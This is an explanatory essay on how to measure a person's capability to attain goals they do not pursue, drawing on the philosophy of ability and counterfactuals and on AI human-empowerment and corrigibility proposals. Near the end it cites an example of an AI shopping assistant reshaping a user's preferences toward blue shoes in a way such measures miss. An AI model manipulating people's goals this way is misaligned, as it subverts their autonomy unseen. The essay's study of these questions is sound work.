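# Measuring how well someone could achieve a goal they will not pursue

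## The question and what must be specified to answer it

We often judge how free, powerful or capable people are by what they could do but will never attempt. A passport adds to a citizen's freedom even if she has no wish to travel. A voter who has backed the same party all her life could still vote for another. To measure this kind of freedom or power, we have to estimate how well people would achieve unpursued goals, meaning goals they do not have and will not act on.

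Suppose Ana lives in a fishing village on a small island. She likes it there and will stay. She will never open a shop or sail to the next island, though she could take a boat from the harbour. If she pursued any one of these goals, her chance of success would be 1 for staying, 0.5 for the shop and 0.3 for the crossing. Nothing she does will test the last two figures, because she will never pursue those goals.

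The 0.3 also depends on what we assume about Ana's situation. It is her chance of getting across if she woke tomorrow wanting to go and set off with the skills she has today. She can handle the boat in calm water but would probably turn back at the first squall. If she had wanted to go for a year, she would have taken lessons, and her chance would be 0.7. The best moves physically open to her would give her a chance of 0.95, but she does not know which moves those are. If the harbour master would lock the boat on learning that she wanted to go, she would never leave the quay, and her chance would be 0.

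All four figures are defensible answers to "how well could Ana sail there?", so anyone who reports a single number has chosen one of them, whether or not they realize it.

### Who wants such a number

Theorists of political freedom have argued about cases like the harbour master's for decades. Kramer (2003), in *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty*, holds that a person's freedom depends on what other people are disposed to do as well as on what they do. On this view, we cannot know whether Ana was free to sail until we know how others would have acted if she had tried, and the harbour master can affect her freedom even if he never turns the key.

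By contrast, liberal theorists of negative freedom have generally treated a lack of interest like Ana's as irrelevant to whether a person is free to do something, according to *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008). One reason is the worry that if desires counted, people could make themselves freer just by changing what they want. This worry goes back to Isaiah Berlin, and *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (Dowding and van Hees, 2007) restates it.

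The strictest of these theorists say that a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent it. On this view, poor seamanship does not make a person unfree. Amartya Sen's capability approach, by contrast, judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Its followers would say that a missing skill can keep someone from reaching the next island as effectively as a padlock, so a figure that ignored Ana's skills would leave out much of what they care about.

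Analysts of voting power similarly rate a voter by how often changing that one vote would change the result, regardless of how the voter intends to vote.

More recently, researchers who want AI systems to leave people able to change course have taken up the question. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. People may seldom use their power to correct an AI, so its value lies largely in what would happen if they did. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system promote human power in general. They define each person's share of that power, "individual power", by the person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A weaker condition, non-obstruction, requires only that switching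 the system on does not reduce how well the person attains any goal in a given set.

Heitzig and Potham consider possible goals because people's actual goals change and outsiders cannot reliably identify them. Their AI system therefore neither knows what anyone actually wants nor forms beliefs about it. Asking whether people could attain their goals also avoids counting wealth that a person cannot use as power. If a guardian saved money in Ana's name but never let her spend any, she would be rich, but her chance of opening a shop would be 0.

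### The general form

The formal proposals describe a person's situation as a *state*, written s, which consists of everything about the world at one moment that affects what can happen next. Ana's state includes the weather, her savings, the condition of the boat, and what she knows and can do.

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. "Shorten sail when the wind rises, turn back if water comes over the side" is part of one. A policy can involve chance, so Ana might turn back two times in three in the same squall. A *goal-conditioned policy* also depends on the person's goal, and π(s,g) stands for what the person would do in situation s if g were their goal. Ana goes down to the quay at dawn if her goal is the crossing, but goes to see the owner of an empty building if it is the shop.

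Write G for the *goal family*, the set of goals under consideration. The measurement then runs as follows.

1. For each goal g in G, find what the person would do, π(s,g).
2. Work out how events would unfold from s if the person acted that way, and score how well they achieve g. The score is the person's *attainment capability* for that goal, C(s,g).
3. Combine the scores into one number.

For Ana, G contains staying, the shop and the crossing, and their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Her actual goal goes through the same steps as the other two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the scoring step as the counterfactual question of how capable a person would be of attaining g if they were pursuing it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*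 (2025) divides the work slightly differently. It defines what it means to achieve a goal, adjusts for the limits of human rationality, and then aggregates. In the scheme above, π covers this adjustment, because a policy that describes a real person will include her mistakes.

### What the form leaves open

Someone still has to decide what to suppose, what to hold fixed, what counts as success, which goals to include and how to combine the scores. The formula shows where each decision enters, but not how to make it.

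We must specify when the imagined Ana starts pursuing the crossing. The probability is 0.3 if she starts today, and 0.7 if she started a year ago, in a state from which π(s,g) leads through a course of sailing lessons. We must also specify how well she pursues her goal. The 0.95 comes from replacing her own policy with the best possible one. That is a legitimate thing to compute, but it is a generous standard. A passenger alone in the cockpit could land an airliner by the same standard, since some sequence of hand movements would do it. Heitzig and Potham instead use a π that models how people behave, including their bounded rationality, and do not assume that anyone acts optimally.

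The answer also depends on what the harbour master does next. Ana's situation and policy can be the same whether the answer is 0.3 or 0, and anyone who answers 0.3 tacitly assumes that he will not intervene. In the set-up that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the AI system acts on the state of the world and has no direct access to the person's goal, so a wish can affect what the system does only through the person's behaviour. If such a system ran the harbour, it could lock the boat after seeing Ana carry sails to the quay or hearing her talk about the trip, but it could not respond to a wish that she kept entirely to herself.

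Success needs a definition too. If Ana either reaches the island or does not, the obvious score is the *probability of success*. Loosely, a probability of 0.3 means that about three in ten attempts would succeed in a long run under the same conditions. If success comes in degrees, the score can be an *expected value*, found by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose arriving before dark is worth 1, arriving the next morning is worth 0.6 and turning back is worth 0, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Ana still has a 0.3 chance of reaching the island, but her expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. The two scores are equal when every result is either a full success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0.

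If G contained only the goal Ana has, she would score 1, even if the harbour master burned the boat. Adding goals makes the measure sensitive to the boat, but it can also change the score when nothing in her life has changed. The average of Ana's three scores is 0.6. Adding "swim to the mainland", which she has no chance of doing, lowers the average to 0.45 but leaves the sum at 1.8.

The method of combining scores also determines how much the dispute about sailing matters. With the average, Ana's overall figure is 0.5 if the harbour master locks the boat, 0.6 with today's skills, 0.73 after a year of wanting to go and 0.82 with the best possible moves. Someone who cared about a person's worst prospect might take the lowest score instead, which gives 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The last two figures are the same because the shop has the lowest score in both cases.

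### What "would" means

For an unpursued goal, C(s,g) depends on a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen if something false were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses an unstruck match to introduce the main difficulty. It seems true that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only given other facts, such as that the match is dry, the room has oxygen and the wind is low. We cannot keep all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. We also cannot choose the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, because that relies on another counterfactual. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out this circularity in 1947.

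Ana's crossing has the same structure. The facts to keep include the boat's sound hull, but obviously not that she will spend all of next week in the village. The answer is 0.3 or 0 depending on whether they also include the harbour master's present good mood.

The most popular answer among philosophers, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker did most to develop in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. On this closest-world reading, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds to ours where A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. So to find out what would happen if Ana attempted the crossing, we look at worlds with the same boat, the same stretch of water and the same habits of mind in Ana, but where she wants to go and acts on it. We ignore worlds where she grew up as a champion sailor,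 because they are less similar to ours. If A is already true, the closest world is usually assumed to be the actual one, so the rule also covers Ana's staying in the village.

This explains why 0.3 and 0.7 need not contradict each other. Adding a condition to an "if" clause can change what follows from it. An Olympic athlete would win the race, but not with a broken leg. Similarly, "if Ana wanted to cross" and "if Ana wanted to cross and had wanted to for a year" can have different closest worlds, with Ana taking sailing lessons only in the second. Arguably, she takes lessons under the shorter clause too, because a wish that grew slowly may be a smaller departure from the actual, contented Ana than a sudden passion for the sea.

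Similarity alone does not settle that question, and most theorists rely on context to settle it. In their standard example, from W. V. Quine, Julius Caesar is in command during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. Lewis accepted this because he thought that counterfactuals are vague and that similarity is vague in a corresponding way. Speakers can manage with such vagueness, but if a measure will be used to rank people's freedom or direct a machine, someone must fix the context in advance and write it down.

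With a chance such as 0.3, Ana arrives in some of the closest worlds where she sets off and turns back in others. Under the rule above, "she would arrive" and "she would fail" are therefore both false. The statement has to include the chance, as in "if she set off, her chance of arriving would be 0.3". On one analysis described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is true when her chance of arriving, given that she set off, was 0.3 shortly before it became settled that she would not go.

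The weak point is "shortly before", because it doesn't specify when it became settled that Ana would never sail. If that happened this morning, the chance may well be 0.3. If it happened last year, when the lessons were still ahead of her, the chance could be closer to 0.7. The formal measures handle the date by attaching every score to a particular state s, so whoever uses them has to specify s.

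## Ability as success if one tried

The attainment capability C(s,g) builds on an old idea of ability. In 1748 David Hume defined liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines: "if we choose to remain at rest, we may", and if we choose to move, we may do that too. G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in *Ethics* (1912), arguing that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. Later philosophers mostly speak of trying rather than choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a version called the conditional analysis, in which a person has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried to.

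Hume and Moore wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if, as determinism holds, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Suppose they fix that Ana never leaves her village. It can still be true that she would reach the next island if she tried. Peter van Inwagen objected that this shows she could have reached it only if the conditional analysis is correct, which an opponent will dispute.

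The definition appeals to anyone who wants to measure ability because it mentions trying, doing and a counterfactual, but not ability itself. If it were correct, we could work out what people can do without already knowing what they can do. On the closest-world reading, we check whether the person succeeds in the closest world in which she tries. The results are mostly right. An ordinary adult would stand up if she tried, and would not clear a house if she tried to jump over it.

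### Missing an easy shot

In "Ifs and Cans" (1956), J. L. Austin attacked the conditional analysis with an example. A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. The closest world in which she tries is the actual one, where she misses, so the analysis implies that she was unable to hole it. But she regularly holes putts like this, and she is annoyed with herself because she could have holed this one.

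Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, count a few non-actual worlds among the closest even when the "if" clause is true. The analysis still fails, as Jaster (2020) points out in *Agents' Abilities*, because the actual world remains among the closest, and a single failure there makes "she would succeed" false.

A more promising reply separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve, because she can do it right then. If she is miles from a court without a racquet, she has only the general ability. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that the analysis concerns specific ability, and that the golfer lacked this on that occasion but kept her general ability.

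This makes specific ability very demanding. Suppose you usually hit the bullseye and the conditions are perfect, but you miss. Jaster argues that if you still had the specific ability to hit it, the conditional analysis is wrong about specific abilities too. If you lacked it, then practically every detail of the situation helps determine what you can do in it. She prefers a scale running from very general abilities to maximally specific ones. A failed attempt proves inability only at the maximally specific end.

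C(s,g) is closer to a specific ability than a general one, because it depends on the state s. To estimate Ana's general ability to make the crossing, we could average her chances over the states she is normally in, including calm days and rough ones.

Using chances also removes much of the trouble with the putt. If the golfer would hole 95 in 100 putts like this one, her chance before the shot was 0.95, and missing does not change that. Talking about chances also fits how people speak. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) observe in *Agentive Modals* that we can naturally say that a golfer is able to make a shot though she might miss. The conditional analysis would make that a contradiction, since "she would make it if she tried" rules out "she might miss if she tried".

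Measuring ability by the chance of success if one tried does not resolve another of their cases. David, who is healthy, can breathe normally for the next five minutes. But if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would become abnormal. His chance of success if he tries is low, even though he will almost certainly breathe normally if he does something else.

### People who could not try

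Austin's golfer has an ability without meeting the condition. In 1968, Keith Lehrer described a man who meets the condition but lacks the ability. The man is offered a bowl of red sweets, but he is unable to touch one because he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, however, he would have taken it, because in the closest world where he makes that choice, he does not have the aversion.

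Mandelkern and colleagues are not completely sure that this man would take a sweet if he tried, because he has a phobia. Jaster avoids the example for a similar reason: it is unclear whether a phobia stops someone from forming the intention or only from carrying it out. She prefers the case of a woman in a coma. A world in which this woman tries to raise her arm must be one in which she is conscious, and there her arm goes up. Replacing "tries" with "wants", "chooses" or "intends" makes no difference, because a coma rules out all of them. Similarly, a brainwashed cult member might walk out easily if she were motivated to leave, but the brainwashing prevents her from ever having that motivation.

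One possible reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rogers Albritton, is that the conditional analysis describes only non-psychological ability. The man can take a sweet in that sense, because his hands work and the bowl is within reach. The reply has some merit, since we might well say that the woman in the coma can still juggle if she is a world-famous juggler. But in an equally good sense she cannot, and a measure of freedom or power that left out this sense would give her the same score in the coma as when she is awake.

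The obvious repair is to add a clause, so that a person can do A if and only if she would do A if she tried, *and she can try*. But the definition now contains the word "can", and if we apply the conditional analysis again, she can try if and only if she would try if she tried to try. Moore took a similar step when he suggested that a person is able to choose if she would choose, supposing she chose to choose. We can then ask whether she can try to try, and so on. If we stop and leave "can" unexplained, the definition is circular. The extra step also wrongly implies that the woman in the coma can try, because in the closest worlds where she tries to try, she is awake.

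In 1973, Donald Davidson proposed putting something other than an action in the "if" clause. Roughly, he held that a person can do A intentionally if she does A whenever she has desires and beliefs that make doing it rational. Desires are not things we do, so the question of whether she can do them does not arise, and there is no regress. However, the man with the aversion is incapable of wanting a red sweet, so supposing that he wants one removes his aversion, just as supposing that he tries does.

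Christopher Peacocke's account, which Jaster discusses, instead requires the attempt to be a close possibility. It must be true that the person would succeed if she tried, and it must be unreasonable to rely on her not trying. This rules out the woman in the coma, since her nurses can safely rely on her not raising her arm.

But Ana's neighbours can also rely on her not sailing away, because she is happy where she is. Taken at face value, Peacocke's condition would make her unable to sail just because she is content. That may be acceptable in a theory of what people can do in the situations they are likely to face, but not in a measure of unpursued goals, which has to distinguish people who are unlikely to pursue a goal from people who are unable to achieve it.

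### Obstacles that depend on the attempt

Ana's harbour master, who locks the boat only if he learns that she wants to go, raises a different problem. On the conditional analysis, she is unable to sail even while the boat is unlocked, because she would fail if she tried.

Philosophers have studied cases with this structure in the theory of dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility. A glass can be fragile even if it would not break when struck, so fragility can't be defined simply as breaking if struck. For example, a glass that would turn into steel the moment before a blow landed is fragile now, but it would not break. C. B. Martin called such cases "finks". A fragile glass stuffed with packing material stays fragile throughout, but the packing would prevent it from breaking, which Mark Johnston called "masking". Human abilities can also be masked. A cramp can mask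 the ability to swim, and shyness can mask the ability to sing.

The natural response is to exclude the interference. David Lewis suggested that a poison is a substance disposed to cause death if someone swallows it *without its antidote*. Bruce Aune had earlier treated abilities the same way, saying that a person can lift something if she would lift it provided that she wanted to, tried to and met no interference.

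Michael Fara used a kazoo to explain what is wrong with this. A kazoo is disposed to buzz when someone blows through it, but you can stop it by stuffing it with paper, waxing the reed, putting a finger over the end or dipping the end in honey. No list of blockers would be complete, and all they have in common is that they are blockers. If we exclude them simply as blockers, the definition becomes trivial, because everyone would do everything they tried to do if nothing prevented it. Ana, for example, would swim to the mainland if the cold, the distance and her own exhaustion did not stop her.

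Jaster adds that even a complete list would not be enough. Two darts players might each hit the bullseye seven times in ten but miss under entirely different conditions. They have the same ability, but we would have to exclude different conditions for each.

In an outline published after his death, Lewis proposed instead that, roughly, a person can do A if there is some basic action that would amount to doing A and no obstacle to her performing it. This requires a theory of obstacles, which he only began. We would need such a theory to decide whether an aversion to red sweets is an obstacle and a lack of interest in them is not.

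In 2008, Fara proposed defining abilities directly in terms of dispositions. A person has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. Since a glass can stay fragile when something would stop it from breaking, a person can keep her ability when something would stop her from exercising it. Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin also defend forms of this "new dispositionalist" view, on which Ana may well keep her ability to sail despite the harbour master.

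Randolph Clarke objected that this leaves out an ordinary sense of "able". If something would prevent me from doing A, and I have no control over its presence or effect, then it is not up to me whether I use my capacity. Vetter and Jaster also argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that the new dispositionalism has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

The dispute matters less if we know what we want to measure. A sailing instructor assessing Ana should ignore the harbour master, because he doesn't affect her sailing skill. Someone assessing her freedom or power must take him into account, because otherwise he could control where she goes without affecting her score.

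### Possibility, control and luck

Another approach defines ability without mentioning trying. Perhaps being able to do A means that doing A is possible, given certain facts about the person and her surroundings. This correctly implies that the woman in the coma cannot raise her arm, because there is no possible world in which she is in that coma and raises it.

Anthony Kenny argued in the mid-1970s that ability does not behave like possibility. Someone holding an ordinary pack of cards face down can, on request, draw a card that is either red or black, but she cannot draw a red card on request, or a black one. If ability were possibility, her ability to draw a red or black card would mean that there is a possible world in which she draws one. The card in that world is either red or black, so it is possible for her to draw a red card or possible for her to draw a black one. She would then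 have at least one of the abilities that she lacks.

Jaster illustrates this with a dartboard. A player who can hit the board will always hit some square millimetre of it, but she may not be able to hit any particular one at will.

The conditional analysis does better here, because trying to draw a red card, trying to draw a black card and trying to draw either are different things. If she tries for red, she may get black. Her attainment capability is 1 for "a red or black card" but 0.5 for "a red card" and 0.5 for "a black card", since half the pack is red. We can therefore infer little about narrow goals from a high score for a broad goal that includes them, which matters when deciding how finely to divide a goal family.

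Kenny also denied that doing something proves you are able to do it. A hopeless darts player might hit the bullseye once in his life and never be able to repeat it. If ability requires control, he was never able to hit it. But it also seems odd to tell someone who has just hit the bullseye that he was unable to. Mandelkern explains that we cannot accept both intuitions, because a person can succeed by a fluke outside her control.

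Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, notes that the timing of an ability claim matters. Before a surfer takes a wave, "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim because it implies that surfing it is within her control. Once she has surfed it, we have to concede that she was able to.

Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, tries to respect both judgements. He rejects the principle that doing something entails being able to do it. But he accepts that if someone *did* it, she *was* able to, and that if she can't do it, she won't. In classical logic these two inferences are equivalent to the principle he rejects, so he needs a different account of "can". Roughly, he holds that a person can do A if there is an action available to her such that, if she takes that action, she will do A. Whether "she will do A" is true depends on what is already settled and what is still open.

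The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 objection by Mandelkern to the idea that at least one sense of ability requires control.

A measure based on the chance of success can avoid this argument. If the hopeless player would hit the bullseye once in a thousand throws, his score is 0.001 both before and after the lucky throw. Whether that counts as being "able" depends on the threshold one chooses.

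### Repairing the analysis

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the person to try something else. On their account, a person can do A if and only if there is some practically available action that, if she tried it, would result in her doing A. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried, for example, to work on a paper. If a freak gust carried a skilled golfer's ball off course, she was still able to make the shot if she would have made it by aiming to the right of a certain tree.

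The account now depends on what "practically available" means. As a rule of thumb, they count an action as available if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it as a way of doing A or of not doing A, and knows that it would have that result. Lehrer's man could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so that action is not available to him, and on this account he is unable to take one.

The knowledge requirement can be read in two ways. Suppose Lizzie has one chance to press one of a hundred buttons, and only the seventh wins a prize. Given what she knows, it is not clear that she can win. A bystander who knows the answer could still say, "She can win; she just has to press the seventh button." Her chance of winning is 0.01 if she presses at random and 1 if she presses the best button. The two readings also give Ana different chances, 0.3 with her own skills and 0.95 with the best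 possible moves.

Which options count as available also depends on the conversation. John turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he isn't able to come because he is going to a film. Since he has decided on the film, we may accept that. But if his friend replies that he is able to come, since he can skip the film, we are inclined to agree with her instead. This describes well how people talk, but a measure of unpursued goals has to use the friend's reading, because otherwise people would lose power whenever they made up their minds.

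Mandelkern and colleagues concede that what a person could reasonably decide on may depend on what she is able to do. Their aim is "elucidation, not reductive analysis", so they do not claim to define ability in terms of something else. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that this is a general failing of conditional accounts. They say that the best recent accounts assume people are able to perform basic actions, which is acceptable in a theory of what "can" means but not in an explanation of what abilities are. They find the same problem in the original conditional analysis and conclude that probably no conditional approach will succeed.

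Jaster replaces the single closest world with many situations. On her "success view", a person has the ability to do A if and only if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations, actual or merely possible, in which she intends to do A. A golfer who misses one putt can still have the ability, because she may succeed in enough of the other situations. The view also allows for degrees of ability, which the conditional analysis cannot fully capture. Suppose one weather forecaster's method is right 99 per cent of the time and another's 55 per cent. The first forecaster is better on the success view because she succeeds in a larger proportion of situations. But on a day when both would be right, the conditional analysis puts them level, since each would succeed if she tried.

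Jaster's view also gives the right answer about the red sweets, whichever kind of phobia the man has. If his aversion prevents him from forming the intention, and we hold the aversion fixed, there are no relevant situations in which he intends to take a sweet, so there is no proportion to calculate and he lacks the ability. If he can form the intention but freezes every time, the proportion is zero. No regress follows, because Jaster requires only that there be a relevant situation in which he has the intention. She does not define this requirement in terms of what he would do if he intended to form the intention.

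It is hard to decide which situations are relevant. We have to hold the coma fixed, or the woman in it will count as able to raise her arm. But if we also held Ana's contentment fixed, there would be no situations in which she intends to sail, and she would count as unable to sail for the same reason. So we must hold comas, brainwashing and phobias fixed while letting contentment vary. This is surely because a contented person is still able to form the intention and a brainwashed one is not, but that explanation uses the notion of ability we were trying to define.

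John Maier accepts something like this conclusion from the start. He takes *options*, the acts open to a person at a given time, as basic, and denies that we can analyse them further in terms of possible worlds. A general ability is then a particular pattern of options. In Lehrer's case, this would mean that taking a red sweet is not one of the man's options, while leaving the bowl alone is. Maier avoids the regress because he does not define options in other terms. But his theory gives us no way to work out which acts are options when we are unsure. Formal models of decision-making usually start with options too, as a list of the actions open to an agent in each state, which someone has to supply.

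### From trying an act to pursuing a goal

All these accounts mainly concern single acts, such as raising an arm or holing a putt. Pursuing a goal can take years and involve many acts, so someone can be likely to succeed at each act but much less likely to achieve the goal. To open a shop, Ana would have to find a building, borrow money, buy stock and so on. If this took five steps and she had a 0.9 chance of completing each one after completing those before it, her chance of opening the shop would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

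Pursuing a goal can also give people abilities they did not have when they started. Lehrer's man cannot try to take a red sweet today, but he might pursue the goal of eating one by next summer and begin by seeing a therapist. If the treatment would probably work, his score for that goal could be high even though his score for taking a sweet now is 0.

People can also often achieve a goal to different degrees. Jaster distinguishes two ways of being better at something. *Reliability* is the proportion of relevant situations in which a person does what she intends, and *achievement* is how well she does it. In what she calls a toy model, she multiplies each by a weight that depends on the context and adds the results. In the crossing example, Ana has a 0.3 chance of arriving and an expected value of 0.26 if a late arrival counts for less. If we treat these as her reliability and her average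 achievement and weight them equally, her score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.28. But failures already count as 0 in the average achievement, so this formula counts reliability twice. Putting all the weight on achievement leaves the expected value.

Finally, people can give up on a goal partway through. When Ana turns back at the first squall, we could say that she pursued the crossing and failed, or that she stopped pursuing it. Supposing that she pursues it to the end whatever happens removes her fear of the squall, just as supposing that the woman in the coma tries to raise her arm removes the coma. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this because π(s,g) can include turning back out of fear. The policy for the woman in the coma is to lie still whatever the goal, and the policy for the man at the bowl is to leave the sweets alone.

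These policies give the right scores without a separate clause about being able to try. But someone still has to work out π(s,g), which means saying what a man with this aversion would do if he wanted a red sweet, when the aversion may be what stops him from wanting one.

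## What stays the same when the goal is changed

Ana's case is milder than that of the man with the aversion, but it raises the same kind of question. If we suppose that she wants to sail to the next island, we must also say which other facts would change with that desire, and each of her four chances comes from a different answer.

| Ana's chance | When she starts wanting to go | How she chooses her moves | What the harbour master does |
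|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tomorrow morning | As she would today | Leaves the boat alone |
| 0.7 | A year ago | As she would after lessons | Leaves the boat alone |
| 0.95 | Tomorrow morning | As well as anyone possibly could | Leaves the boat alone |
| 0 | Tomorrow morning | As she would today | Locks the boat |

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, distinguish some of these choices. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) describe a planning task by the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the initial state and the goal. They sort earlier work by which of these it changes. For example, delivering one package instead of two because a delivery truck is low on fuel changes the goal, while building a new road changes the actions available to the truck.

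In these terms, we get 0.3 by changing only Ana's goal. To get 0.7, we also change the initial state, because she now begins with a year of lessons behind her. To get 0, we change her available actions, because she cannot take a locked boat. The lock is a result of her new goal, so anyone who changes the goal but keeps the old list of actions will miss it. The scheme doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.95, because any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution to a planning task, whether or not Ana would think of it.

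### The smallest departure from history

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) asked what happens to the past when we suppose that the present is different. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

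Lewis called the second argument "back-tracking" because it reasons from a changed present to a changed past. He thought that we accept such reasoning in some conversations but not ordinarily. On the standard reading, the quarrel still took place, Jim somehow overcomes his pride, and Jack refuses.

Ana's contentment is like Jim's pride. Someone could argue, by back-tracking, that she would want to sail only if she had grown up restless, and that she would then have learned to sail properly and would have a good chance. On the standard reading, she wakes up tomorrow wanting to sail, with the same past and the same skills, and her chance is 0.3.

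Lewis described a simple method for ordinary cases like this. We keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the time in question, make the supposed change with as little other difference as possible, and let events unfold according to the actual laws of nature. He thought this method too rigid for a general theory, partly because it cannot handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails".

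Lewis's preferred theory usually gives the same results. It puts great weight on matching actual history perfectly for as long as possible, allows a small violation of the laws of nature to start the change, and gives little or no weight to approximate resemblance. This helps answer the earlier question of whether a slow-growing wish would be a smaller departure from the actual Ana than a sudden one. A slow-growing wish might be more in character, but on Lewis's theory it is the larger departure because the perfect match with actual history would end a year earlier.

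The change cannot be instantaneous, however. If a match lay still a foot from the striking surface until the moment someone struck it, it would have to travel that foot instantly. Lewis therefore allowed a short transition period, and he thought there might be no fact about exactly how it would go. Ana needs a transition too if she is content on Monday evening and packing on Tuesday morning. Perhaps a cousin on the next island writes to her, or she has a vivid dream.

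### Setting the goal and leaving its causes alone

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, has a more direct method. His models consist of variables, each with an equation for how it depends on its immediate causes. To *intervene* on a variable, we replace its equation with the value we want and leave the other equations alone. Ana's upbringing may have influenced both her goals and her skills. If we intervene on her goal, her later behaviour changes, but her upbringing and present skills do not.

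Intervening on a goal is different from learning that someone has it. Suppose 60 per cent of the islanders who want to make the crossing have had lessons. Those with lessons have a 0.7 chance of succeeding, and those without have a 0.3 chance. If we learn only that an islander wants to go, we should put her chance at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. But we know that Ana has had no lessons, and changing her goal doesn't change that, so her chance is 0.3.

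Lewis and Pearl agree about that case, but they can disagree when whatever produces the wish has other effects. Suppose the harbour master reads the island's post. If Ana got the idea from a cousin's letter, he would lock the boat and her chance would be 0. If she got it from a dream, he would not find out in time to lock the boat, and her chance would be 0.3. If the letter and the dream are equally small departures from history, then on Lewis's account it is not true that her chance would be 0.3, nor that it would be 0. Pearl's intervention gives 0.3, because it changes her goal without a letter or a dream.

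An intervention and Lewis's method can also give different scores to people whose minds keep them from having the goal. Under an intervention, the man with the aversion wants a red sweet and still has the aversion. He takes one and scores 1 if the aversion only stopped him from wanting a sweet, but he fails and scores 0 if it also freezes his hand. The woman in the coma scores 0, because her coma would keep her arm still even if we could add the wish. With Lewis's method, we would need to know whether the smallest change that gave the man the wish would also remove his aversion, and it is hard to see how we could judge that by similarity.

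Pearl's method avoids the question of whether a person *can* want something by leaving out why she doesn't want it. A brainwashed cult member who would easily walk out if she wanted to gets the same high score as a member who stays because she likes the company. We wanted a measure that would not lower Ana's score for being content, but the same rule also keeps brainwashing from lowering the cult member's score.

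Such a measure detects when something prevents a person from achieving a goal, but not when something changes the person's goals. Alexander Turner, the researcher who proposed non-obstruction, gives an example of the first kind of interference. Someone asks an AI system for help choosing shoes and ends up buying blue ones no matter what she wanted, so her score for "buy red shoes" is low. If the system instead made her love blue shoes, but she would still have bought red ones had she wanted them, her score would not fall.

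### How long she has wanted it

We can get 0.7 without back-tracking by supposing that Ana began wanting to sail a year ago. On Lewis's account, we then keep history fixed until shortly before that date, and on Pearl's, we set her goal at that date. On both accounts, the lessons are an effect of her wanting to sail.

A single change might not last, though. If we set Ana's goal on one day last year and leave the causes of her later goals as they were, her contentment will probably return within a week and she will never book a lesson. To get 0.7, we have to keep the goal in place all year, so that the imagined Ana may still turn back in fear but never loses interest. Heitzig and Potham do something similar in their formula for attainment capability. They allow people's goals to change in real life, but calculate each score as if the person acted on the same goal at every step until she reached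 it or the model ended.

We can also let Ana start today but give her more time. If her goal is to reach the next island within two years, π(s,g) includes a course of lessons, and her chance may be about 0.7 without any change to the past. Philosophers sometimes separate competence (someone already knows French) from potentiality (she would know it after a course) and opportunity (she knows it and is awake to use it). The score reflects mostly competence and opportunity when the deadline is short, and includes some of her potential when it is long. A coastguard planning an evacuation tonight needs the short-deadline score, while someone asking how open Ana's future is needs the long-deadline score.

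Ana's beliefs raise the same question as her skills. Suppose she wrongly believes that the next island has no safe place to land, and this is partly why she has never considered going. On a back-tracking reading, the belief disappears along with her lack of interest. On the standard reading, or under an intervention, she keeps the belief at least until she asks someone, and it may prevent her from setting out.

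False beliefs can also make a person's own estimate of her chances differ from her real chances. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* uses both. In its model, the person acts on an estimate based on her beliefs about what others will do, while the power measure is based on how they actually behave. If Ana thinks the harbour master will let her leave but he would actually lock the boat, her own estimate is 0.3 and her effective chance is 0. If she wrongly thinks he would lock it, she may never go down to the quay, and her effective chance may again be close to 0.

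### Ableness and other people

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished *ability* from *ableness*. Roughly, an ability is something a person can do under suitable conditions, while ableness is what she can do under the conditions she actually faces. A poor man has the ability to eat caviar but not the ableness, because he can't afford it. Ana's seamanship is an ability, but whether she is able to get across this week also depends on the boat, her money and the harbour master.

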